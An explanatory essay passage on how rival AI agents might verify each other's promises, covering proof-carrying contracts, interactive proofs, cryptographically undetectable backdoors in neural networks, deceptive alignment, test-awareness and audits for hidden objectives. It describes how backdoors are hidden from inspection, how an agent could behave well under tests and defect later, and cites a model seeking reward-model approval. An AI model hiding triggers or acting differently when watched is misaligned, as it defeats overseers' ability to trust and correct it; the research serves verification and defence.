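Even with a fast and exact checker, B would have to say precisely what to check. This is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the promise concerns a single choice between two actions. To check a promise not to attack, B needs a definition of an attack and a model of the world that predicts which actions would amount to one. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise how a protein binds to its target. The work might seem harmless today but become dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to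 rely on a similar interaction. B cannot solve this by studying A's code, because the missing information is about the world.

### Making the prover do the work

Finding a proof can be far harder than checking one, so B can leave the finding to A and only check the result. George Necula developed this idea in 1997 as proof-carrying code. The recipient of a program publishes the safety rules the program must follow. The sender supplies the program with a proof that it follows them, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't need to trust the sender or know how the sender found the proof.

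Rice's theorem is much less of an obstacle to this kind of verification, because B only needs an algorithm that checks whether a given text is a valid proof, which is a routine calculation, rather than one that decides whether any given agent is honest. If A cannot find a proof, B declines to rely on A.

AI has made proofs much easier to find. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of that theorem. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a collaborative platform whose map of theorem statements helped them decide what to prove next. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an especially good use of language models because their errors do no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. The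 checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

Until recently, proving properties of software took too much work for almost any purpose. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how the AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs totaled 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Comparing the two by size somewhat overstates the advance, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show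 only that a program will not crash.

The new proofs cover all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). That is about 2 to the power of 512 million inputs, far too many to test one by one. A proof can cover them because a single step can deal with a whole class of inputs. The 2ᴸ in Melo and colleagues' calculation is therefore the amount of work needed to check a program without using its structure, and a program with enough structure can take far less work to check.

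These proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof covering everything that one compiled program does on the much more common x86 chips. Because the proof is about the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler. Anything outside the model can still fail. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) reports that testing a verified compression program with random inputs revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software it runs on. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing what to prove and how to model it.

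All of this is conventional software, which programmers wrote in pieces they could understand. Nobody has shown that a similar effort could prove anything as complicated as a promise about a large neural network.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A prover can also convince a verifier by answering questions. Suppose A claims that its agent defects on none of the 2³⁰⁰ possible messages in the example above. The two sides first convert the formula into a polynomial f with 300 variables, which equals 1 for every message that triggers a defection and 0 for every other message. A's claim is then that the values of f for all the messages add up to 0. B can test this as follows, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime number larger than 2³⁰⁰:

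1. A sends a polynomial g with one variable, and claims that it is what remains of f after adding up over the other 299 variables.
2. B checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the total that A claimed.
3. B picks a random number r and asks A to show that g(r) is correct. This is a claim like the original one, but with one variable fewer.
4. After 300 rounds no variables are left, and B calculates f once, at the point given by its random numbers, to see whether it matches A's last answer.

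If the original claim is false, A can only pass step 2 by sending the wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d are equal at most at d points, so a random r will almost certainly leave A with another false claim to defend in the next round, and B will catch the error at the end. For a formula with up to 1,000 clauses, the chance that A cheats successfully is less than 1 in 10⁸⁰. Being more intelligent doesn't help A cheat, because A cannot predict B's random numbers.

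Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result, written IP = PSPACE, means that a weak verifier can use random questions to check the answers of an immensely powerful prover that it doesn't trust.

But A has to be that powerful even if it is telling the truth. To write down g, it must add up the values of f over 2²⁹⁹ combinations, unless the formula has structure that allows a shortcut. A superintelligent agent would have much more computing power than people do, but nowhere near enough for this. So an interactive proof lets B check A's honesty without brute force, but A still needs brute force to produce the proof.

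It is more practical to prove that a particular action follows a particular rule. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) shows how to turn such rules into polynomials, where 0 means true and any positive number means false. The statement a = b becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. For instance, an agent could show that it is paying the right amount to the right hotel by proving that (total − price − fee)² + (payee − hotel)² = 0. It would attach a short cryptographic proof of this to the payment, and the verifier could check the proof without repeating the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof could also keep the price secret.

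As Gabbay notes, such a certificate doesn't show that the rule was the right one. Many short proofs of this kind also depend on cryptography that is reliable only if the prover cannot solve certain mathematical problems, so a sufficiently intelligent prover might be able to forge them.

### Sending a simple delegate

An agent too complicated to prove anything about could send a delegate, a short program that negotiates for it. Two agents dividing $100 might each submit a page of code that specifies which splits to accept. Each agent could then prove things about the other's delegate without seeing the other agent's own code, which might reveal weaknesses or secrets. The delegates could even meet inside a sealed program that reveals only the outcome. Since DUPOC defects against anything it cannot analyse, each agent would have good reason to keep its delegate simple.

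However, the agreement is worthless if the agents behind the delegates don't honour it. A could send a sincere delegate that has no information about A's real plans, collect whatever B concedes, and then break the deal. B's proof about the delegate would be correct, but A would be the one acting. The arrangement works only if a simple program controls whatever the agreement is about, because B can then check that program instead of A's mind.

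### Proof-Carrying Contracts

The Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues propose is a program of this kind. In their travel agency example, the parties have to settle many terms before the agent can start work. The contract caps spending, sets a minimum hotel rating, and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. The Airlock holds 300 euros, which it pays to the agency if the agency's agent proves that it has obtained a visa and bookings for three nights. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back. No formula defines a good hotel, so the two sides agree on an AI model and a prompt, and treat the resulting rating as final.

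Each tool that the agent can use, such as booking a hotel or sending the passport, comes with a model of everything that might happen when the agent uses it. Both sides also confirm that the Airlock is running the software they agreed on, using remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which program it is running. The agent then works as follows:

1. It chooses an action and writes a proof that the action is allowed.
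2. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to show. In every situation that fits what the agent has seen, and for every outcome that the tool's model allows, the contract's constraints must still hold.
3. The Airlock checks the proof, then either carries out the action or returns an error message.

Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the constraints, and D(s, s′) that the action could lead from s to s′. The proof must show that D(s, s′) implies C(s′) for every s that satisfies C and fits what the agent has seen. It must also show that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise an action that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because it would have no outcomes to violate the constraints.

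In the example, the agency's agent first tries to book the Belvedere, the hotel that pays commission, before getting a rating for it, and the Airlock refuses. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same answer because the Airlock has recorded it. It books the Hotel Aurora instead, which has a rating of 8, for 900 euros. It could then prove that another booking for 1,000 euros would stay within the 2,000-euro budget, but not one for 1,200. When the agent reads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address and tries to comply, the Airlock blocks it without having to recognise the email as a trick. The Airlock also refuses to pay the 300 euros until the agent has the visa.

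Proofs take time to write, and the world may change in the meantime. Each proof must therefore remain valid for a stated number of the Airlock's routine steps, and the Airlock discards the request if those steps run out. Between the agent's actions, the Airlock checks the deadline and closes the contract if necessary.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold at every moment, whatever the agent is like and whatever it tries. This is consistent with Rice's theorem. They acknowledge that no general procedure can decide every statement that might come up, but the Airlock never has to decide one. If the agent cannot find a proof in time, it cannot act, even if the action would have been harmless. Undecidability can therefore make the family miss a good hotel, but it cannot lead to a broken contract.

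The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the Airlock. If the agency's agent also had the family's card number, it could book the Belvedere on the hotel's own website. The guarantee also requires the tools' models to include everything that could happen, and the Airlock's records to match the world. For example, a payment might appear to be within budget because the hotel has not yet reported a fee. Finally, the contract has to express what the parties mean. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a contract could require a flight and a hotel but omit the requirement that their dates match. An agent could follow every rule in that contract and still arrange a useless trip.

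So far the design covers one agent under one contract, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma both sides must be bound. Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources to a second paper. They have not yet measured how often agents would find the proofs they need, or how much effort this would take. They warn that a device that makes promises credible can make threats credible too.

One part of the travel contract, the hotel ratings, has no proof. An AI model supplies the ratings, and a hotel could write its description to win a high score. The Airlock can establish which model gave the Aurora an 8 and what evidence it received, but whether the Aurora deserves an 8 depends on what happens inside a neural network.

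## Obfuscation and hidden behaviour in model weights

Once B has the weights of A's neural network, it can calculate what the network will do in any situation B can describe. But B has to check situations one at a time, and there are far more than it could ever try. Suppose A's agent keeps every promise unless it receives a message containing a particular 300-bit code that only A knows. B could test the agent for billions of years without trying that code, so it would have to find the exception by studying the weights.

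A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a program or model that only someone holding a secret can trigger. The undecidability results concern worst-case programs, which an honest agent can avoid by adopting a simpler design. Backdoors raise a different problem because the prover has designed its network to pass inspection.

### Making a program unreadable

The crudest way to build such an agent is to store the code in the program and compare every message with it. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that anyone who reads the program will then find the code. To prevent this, A could obfuscate the program, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can tell how it works by reading it.

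Cryptographers have a precise version of this idea, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, an indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites either one so that no efficient algorithm can tell which it started with. Efficient here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible code.

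This definition promises nothing about programs that behave differently, so it may not seem much use for hiding a betrayal. The reason it helps is roughly as follows:

1. Suppose A's agent will defect if a message meets a certain condition, but no message can meet it. The agent then behaves exactly like an honest one, so after obfuscation B cannot tell the two apart.
2. Now suppose A replaces the condition with one that only its secret code meets. Cryptography supplies pairs of conditions like these that no efficient algorithm can tell apart.
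3. B therefore cannot tell the treacherous agent from the honest one.

Researchers began studying indistinguishability obfuscation in 2001, and in 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve it if several well-studied problems are as hard as they seem. It is still far too slow for practical use.

### What the verifier can see and compute

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, turned undetectability into a precise claim. Imagine that A tosses a coin, trains a network honestly if it lands heads and plants a backdoor if it lands tails. B receives the network and guesses which it was. The backdoor is undetectable if B can do hardly any better than guessing at random. There are three versions of this claim, which differ in what B has to work with:

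- In black-box undetectability, B can send the network inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see the weights, and has to use efficient algorithms.
- In computational white-box undetectability, B has all the weights but still has to use efficient algorithms.
- In statistical white-box undetectability, B has all the weights and unlimited computing power.

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers every classifier, or model that sorts inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides who gets a loan. The company can plant a backdoor that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one through tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the amount. The theorem assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Even if the bank can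 query both the original model and the backdoored one, no efficient algorithm will find a single application that they treat differently. Seeing some doctored applications doesn't help anyone make new ones either.

Hidden behaviour makes simulation a weaker basis for cooperation. B might run a copy of A's agent a million times and see it cooperate every time, even though A could still make it defect at will by sending it a particular input. B's best protection may be to limit what the agent can receive. If everything that reaches the agent fits into 30 bits, there are only about a billion possible inputs, and B can try them all. But an agent with a camera takes in millions of bits at a time, so B could not test every possible input.

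### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

Hiding behaviour is harder when B has the weights, and the white-box theorems cover fewer networks. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their white-box results for two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, both of which use random numbers. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in how it picks these numbers. B cannot detect this efficiently, even if the trainer reveals the numbers.

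The theorem for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no fast solution. The theorem for ReLU networks assumes the same of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few of the measurements in a noisy dataset.

Suppose a training method produces classifiers whose answers never change because of a tiny change in the input. If a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor using that method, it can also produce a classifier that looks just as reliable to B, but in which a tiny change to any input can reverse the answer. In that case, B cannot get a guarantee of good behaviour by inspecting the finished classifier.

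Kalavasis and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to any training method, provided that the trainer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. They assume that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also extend the method to language models by further assuming that the attacker can hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

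Obfuscation can hide a backdoor from B only if honest trainers also obfuscate their networks, because otherwise B could reject every obfuscated network. They might well want to, since a network's weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data. Two rival agents would have even more to protect. If B accepts obfuscated networks so that honest agents can keep their secrets, it must also accept the risk of backdoors.

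*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), studies backdoors in ordinary, already trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Undetectability is hard to define here because nobody knows how likely honest training was to produce any given set of weights. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has a little random noise added to its weights. They assume that the noise is too small to change any of the copy's answers, so a detector that rejected the copy would be raising a false alarm. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the backdoored network from the noisy copy.

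The attack was tested on nine combinations of network design and image collection. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detection programs had an average advantage of 0.12 across the nine combinations, where 0 means guessing at random. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a verifier might notice if it knew the original network's accuracy.

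The theorem also doesn't rule out B being able to tell noisy weights from untouched ones. If B can, it could refuse to trust A unless nobody has added noise, and an honest A would lose nothing by agreeing to this condition. A company that screens thousands of uploaded models, by contrast, might not want to reject every noisy one.

### A secret that unlimited computing power cannot reveal

A verifier with enough computing power could defeat all the backdoors above. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for networks that meet three conditions:

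1. The first layer uses a table of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, to compress n inputs into a smaller number of outputs, m. Training leaves this table unchanged.
2. The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much, so similar inputs to these layers give similar outputs, and different inputs give different ones.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

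The trainer's secret is a pattern that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost exactly the same. The original and changed inputs are said to collide. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the secret can efficiently find even one pair that collides nearly as closely. The trainer's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

Bogdanov and colleagues measure undetectability by total variation distance, which is 0 if two random processes produce the same results with the same probabilities, and 1 if their results never overlap. If the distance between honest and backdoored training is d, the best possible verifier guesses correctly with probability ½ + d/2. They prove that d is at most about √(m/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. For a network that compresses a million inputs to 100, √(m/n) is 0.01. If d were 0.01, even a verifier with unlimited computing power would be right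 only 50.5% of the time. The bound can't be much lower, because B can get close to it just by adding the squares of the numbers in the first layer.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help a verifier detect this kind of backdoor, because honest networks have colliding inputs too. The first layer squeezes so many possible inputs into so little space that some of them have to land almost on top of each other. A backdoored network differs only in that its trainer knows where some of the collisions are. A verifier with unlimited computing power could work out everything the network does and find the collisions by exhaustive search, but it would find them in an honest network as well, so it couldn't tell whether the trainer had known about them.

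By then it would hardly matter, because B would know everything A knew. No amount of intelligence can reliably determine from the weights whether A holds a secret, because they don't contain enough information. The difficulty of finding the collisions is computational, so a much faster verifier might overcome it.

The secret also gives the trainer less control than the word "backdoor" suggests. The trainer can use it to find a second input that gets nearly the same output, but cannot choose that output. The theorem therefore does not show that A can make an agent defect on command, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger kinds of control are possible.

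The theorem is also weak for networks that compress their inputs only a little. The researchers' demonstration network reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. They have not yet calculated the exact distance. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the secret produced collisions hundreds of millions of times closer than three other algorithms could find, but the statistical guarantee does not cover secrets this strong.

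The same secret could help with verification. If A needs to show that a network is its own work, it could produce a collision that nobody else can find. A zero-knowledge proof would let A prove repeatedly that it trained the network without revealing the secret.

### Catching a trigger when it arrives

B doesn't have to decide in advance whether a network has a backdoor. It could wait and examine each input as it comes in. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), studies this with a game:

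1. The attacker chooses an honest function and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger, and on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

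A defender with unlimited computing power can sample the function's answers to some random inputs, learn from them how the function usually behaves, and predict its answer to the input in question. The defender does this several times and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the function's actual answer differs from the majority prediction, the defender rejects it. This works because the alterations are so rare that most samples miss them.

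How well the defence works depends on how varied the possible functions are. Christiano and colleagues measure this with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender's chance of error is roughly the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs on which the attacker changes the function's answer. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changes the answer on one input in 10 million, the defender is wrong about once in 10,000 games.

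A defender with limited computing power can still win if the functions are efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can learn to predict them from examples. The defender can sometimes win without learning the function, as with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, an attacker who wants to change very few answers has to put the change at the end of an unusually long series. The defender then only has to count the questions leading to an answer, which is much faster than learning the whole tree.

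If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect backdoors in general programs noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the input that triggers the backdoor. Neural networks can imitate any of these programs, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for all networks. One might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

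The weakness of this game as a model of two rival agents is that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas A would choose its own, perhaps the day on which B disarms. Christiano and colleagues use a random trigger because otherwise the attacker could start with the treacherous function and "alter" it into the honest one, and the defender couldn't tell which was the original. B is in much the same position, because if A has always intended to defect on one particular day, there was never an honest version for B to compare it with.

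### Removing a backdoor without finding it

B might be able to remove a backdoor that it cannot detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers, on a scale that wraps around like a clock, but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find x + y, B picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Because this takes three uses of the program, the answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. B can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which is almost certain to be right, without finding out which sums the program gets wrong.

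The same idea works for some machine learning models. If the correct answers are close to a linear function of n inputs, B can clean up the model's answer to any particular question without any correct examples of its own, using a number of queries that doesn't depend on n. Learning the function from scratch would take at least about n examples. However, small errors in the model can grow by a factor proportional to n. A similar method works for polynomials, and another produces an entire clean model for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

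These methods assume nothing about the model except that it is usually accurate, which B can check by testing it on a few examples. But they need the correct answers to follow one of these simple patterns, and few tasks that B would want a large neural network for are likely to be that simple.

Other ways of disabling a backdoor are less reliable. B could train the network a little more to try to disrupt the hidden behaviour, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that the backdoors in their black-box theorem can survive this. In the experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, further training weakened the backdoor more in some networks than in others. B could also add random noise to every input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

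Removal makes most sense for a tool that B will run itself, such as the AI model that rates hotels in a travel contract. The correct rating for a hotel doesn't depend on what the model's trainer wants, so B has a right answer to recover. Whether A will keep its promise depends on A, so there is no independent answer to recover. Even if B could produce a clean version of A's network, A would keep using its own.

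### When both sides are superintelligent

The theorems about undetectable backdoors all depend at least partly on conjectures that certain problems have no fast solution. Many capable people have tried and failed to find one, but a superintelligent agent might succeed. AI has already weakened one cryptographic scheme that experts had examined closely.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000.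 The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Earlier work had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry would make HAWK easier to attack, and the model found one.

The attack halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day.

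This doesn't undermine any of the backdoor theorems. The attack is specific to HAWK and doesn't affect lattice cryptography in general. It still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the original security, although HAWK would lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive. An agent hiding a backdoor could respond to a similar attack by using a longer secret. If a problem has no fast solution, each extra bit adds very little work for the hider and can double the work for the verifier. Making both sides more intelligent then helps the hider, unless the verifier finds a fast method, which may not exist.

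If B does find one, it may lose as much as it gains. Digital signatures and many short proofs depend on similar conjectures, and remote attestation depends on signatures. If one-way functions didn't exist, neither the black-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues nor secure digital signatures would be possible. The question-and-answer proofs that use only B's random numbers would still work, because they don't depend on any problem being hard.

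The best outcome for verification would be if lattice problems and sparse PCA turned out to be easy while one-way functions still existed. B could then detect some backdoors that it can't detect now, and still trust signatures based on other problems. Agents can't bring this about, though, because they can't change how hard a problem is.

The agents may not know which outcome they are in. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack and then published it, but an agent that made a similar discovery about its rival's cryptography would have good reason to keep it secret. B might then rely on signatures that A can forge. A also has to worry that B can already detect what it has hidden in the weights, or will be able to later, since B can keep the weights and re-examine them as it learns more. This might deter A from planting a backdoor that has to stay hidden for years.

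### Training a network together

B would be in a stronger position if it could watch the training instead of inspecting the result. In the white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues, the trainer's only dishonest step is choosing the random numbers, so a trainer that couldn't choose them couldn't plant these backdoors.

B could supply the numbers instead, but then B could plant a backdoor of its own. It would be safer for the two agents to generate them together:

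1. Each agent picks a list of random numbers and publishes a cryptographic hash of it.
2. Both agents reveal their lists, and each checks the other's against the hash.
3. They add the two lists together, on a scale that wraps around like a clock, and use the result for training.

If at least one agent picks its list at random, the total is random, because the hashes prevent either agent from changing its list after seeing the other's. An agent that doesn't like the total could still refuse to reveal its list, so both would have to treat a refusal as a failed inspection. This procedure needs a secure hash function, so it too depends on a hardness conjecture.

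The trainer then has to prove that it used these numbers with the agreed algorithm and data. Methods exist for proving that someone carried out a computation correctly, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The supervision must also continue until the network is in its final form, because Choudhary and colleagues plant their backdoors in networks that have already finished training, and Kalavasis and colleagues plant theirs when they obfuscate the network.

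A more serious difficulty is that the two sides have to agree on how to train the network. If A contributes only computing power, B can specify everything else. But if A also chooses the data or designs the algorithm, it has many more opportunities to cheat. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case to future work. A superintelligent agent may also not want to explain its training choices to a rival, because its knowledge of how to train other agents might be among its most valuable secrets.

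Joint training also comes too late for agents that already exist, unless they are willing to start again. It would better suit Clifton's proposal, in which two agents build a new one to carry out a treaty, because neither would have had a chance to plant a secret in it.

The new agent might still be treacherous even if nobody planned it. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly because a network might learn to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing, which they call deceptive alignment. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction, but that it could plausibly produce a network that is hard to interpret in a looser sense. A full record of the training might help the two agents find such behaviour, but they would still have to work out what goals their network had learned.

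## Inferring an agent's goals from its weights and behaviour

Suppose B has A's true weights and is deciding whether to trust A. B could check whether A will keep a particular promise, or try to work out what A wants. Promises are easier to check because both sides can write down in advance which actions would break one. B can then look for such an action, or for a proof that none will occur. No list of actions defines a goal, because agents with different goals can act the same way. For example, an agent that wants peace and an agent that wants to conquer B but is still too weak will both keep a truce today.

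A can also choose its commitments with B's limits in mind, for example by submitting DUPOC or working through an Airlock. It has much less choice about its goal, which is whatever its training produced. Even if A wants B to understand it, A may not know how to identify that goal in its own weights.

### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an observer cannot infer A's goals from its behaviour without further assumptions. They considered an AI trying to learn what a person wants, but the argument applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown. They split the agent into a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into choices and includes whatever mistakes the agent tends to make. The choices are all that an observer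 sees.

Say A can either keep a truce or attack, and always keeps the truce. At least three kinds of agent would do this:

| | Reward for truce | Reward for attack | What the planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful agent | 1 | 0 | The highest reward |
| Backwards agent | −1 | 0 | The lowest reward |
| Indifferent agent | 0 | 0 | The truce, whatever the rewards |

An agent that scores attacking above peace, but always picks the option it scores lowest, will choose peace, just like an agent that prefers peace and picks the option it scores highest. Any agent's behaviour can be explained in two opposite ways like this. Suppose a planner p and a reward R produce some behaviour, and define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p combined with −R produces exactly the same behaviour, because the two minus signs cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann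 assume that the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation, so more observation can't show which explanation is right.

If B knew that much, it could predict A without knowing A's goal. The goal matters when something changes, such as when A upgrades to a planner that always picks the action with the highest reward. The peaceful agent would then carry on as before, the backwards agent would attack, and the indifferent agent might do either.

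It is natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. This can't separate the peaceful agent from the backwards one, because two minus signs add almost nothing to a program. It also favours absurd explanations, for the following reason:

1. Any explanation that fits A's behaviour can be used to calculate that behaviour, by running the planner on the reward.
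2. Given the behaviour, a short program can build a new reward function, which gives 1 to whatever A does and 0 to everything else.
3. Combining this reward with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward gives a new explanation that fits perfectly.
4. These steps need only a few lines of code, so the new explanation is at most a few lines longer than the simplest one.

According to this explanation, A wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a reasonable explanation of a human would be much longer, because it would have to describe our biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

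### Assumptions that narrow the choice

B can do better if it assumes something about A's planner. If A always acts optimally, and B can watch it in every possible environment, B can work out A's reward function up to scale and an added constant, neither of which affects A's preferences. But B most needs to see A in environments where A could safely betray it, and B can't easily arrange those.

A weaker assumption is noisy rationality, under which A usually picks better options but sometimes makes mistakes. In the standard version, A picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If A keeps the truce 88% of the time and attacks the other 12%, B can infer that A values the truce about 2 units more, because 88/12 is roughly e². The assumption rules out the backwards agent, which would usually pick the worse option. The inference fails when mistakes are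 systematic, because an agent that keeps making the same mistake looks as if it wants the result.

Superintelligent agents might have fewer systematic biases than people, which would make these assumptions safer. But a highly rational A would also realise that B is inferring its goals from its behaviour. If A plans to attack in ten years, keeping the truce until then is optimal, and B can discover the plan only if it considers rewards that A would receive in ten years.

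People routinely manage to judge one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Two AI systems with different designs may not share any such assumptions.

Access to A's weights gives B evidence that the theorem doesn't cover. B could look for the part of the network that seems to score outcomes, change the scores in a copy, and see whether the copy behaves differently. An indifferent agent would keep the truce despite the change. But B still has to assume that those scores represent what A ultimately wants, and not, say, how useful peace is for some later purpose. The network might not have separate parts for planning and reward. So reading the weights can eliminate some explanations of A's behaviour,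 but B needs a theory of how goals appear in networks like A's to choose among the rest.

### What passing a test leaves open

Most tests of AI systems measure only behaviour. If B tests A's agent in 3,000 randomly chosen situations and it behaves well every time, B can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations of that kind. This is little evidence of how the agent would behave in a situation that B would never have included in the sample, such as the day B disarms.

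The result is even weaker if A can tell a test from the real occasion. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers agents that receive some signal related to whether they are being tested, which could be as slight as a difference in how people phrase their requests. He shows that if agents can act on this signal, a finite set of tests cannot establish that an agent is aligned. Passing shows only that it is one of the agents that behave well under those tests, some of which may behave very differently elsewhere. The tests are still useful, because failing one reveals a real problem.

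B could respond by making its tests harder to recognise. Suppose that A loses the whole deal, worth 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma used above, if it defects in a test, while defecting in the real game raises its payoff from 2 to 3. A then gains by defecting only if it thinks the chance that the game is real is more than 2/3. If a successful betrayal were worth 100 more than cooperation, the threshold would fall to 1 in 51, and B would need at least 50 convincing tests for every real opportunity. It is hard to see how B could stage even one convincing test in which it appears to hand over its weapons to a superintelligence.

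Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, might at least let B detect when A suspects a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text, into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so. On a standard set of programming problems the figure was 26%, compared with under 1% in real conversations.

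These percentages are reliable only if the tool is accurate, and it sometimes invents details. Anthropic can detect false details about the text the model was reading, but has more difficulty checking the tool's descriptions of the model's reasoning.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers can measure how well such tools work by training a model to have a secret and seeing whether auditors find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model that had learned to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. The teams' techniques included the sparse autoencoder, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski,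 Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations down into a larger number of features, few of which are active at once, so that people can try to work out what each one represents.

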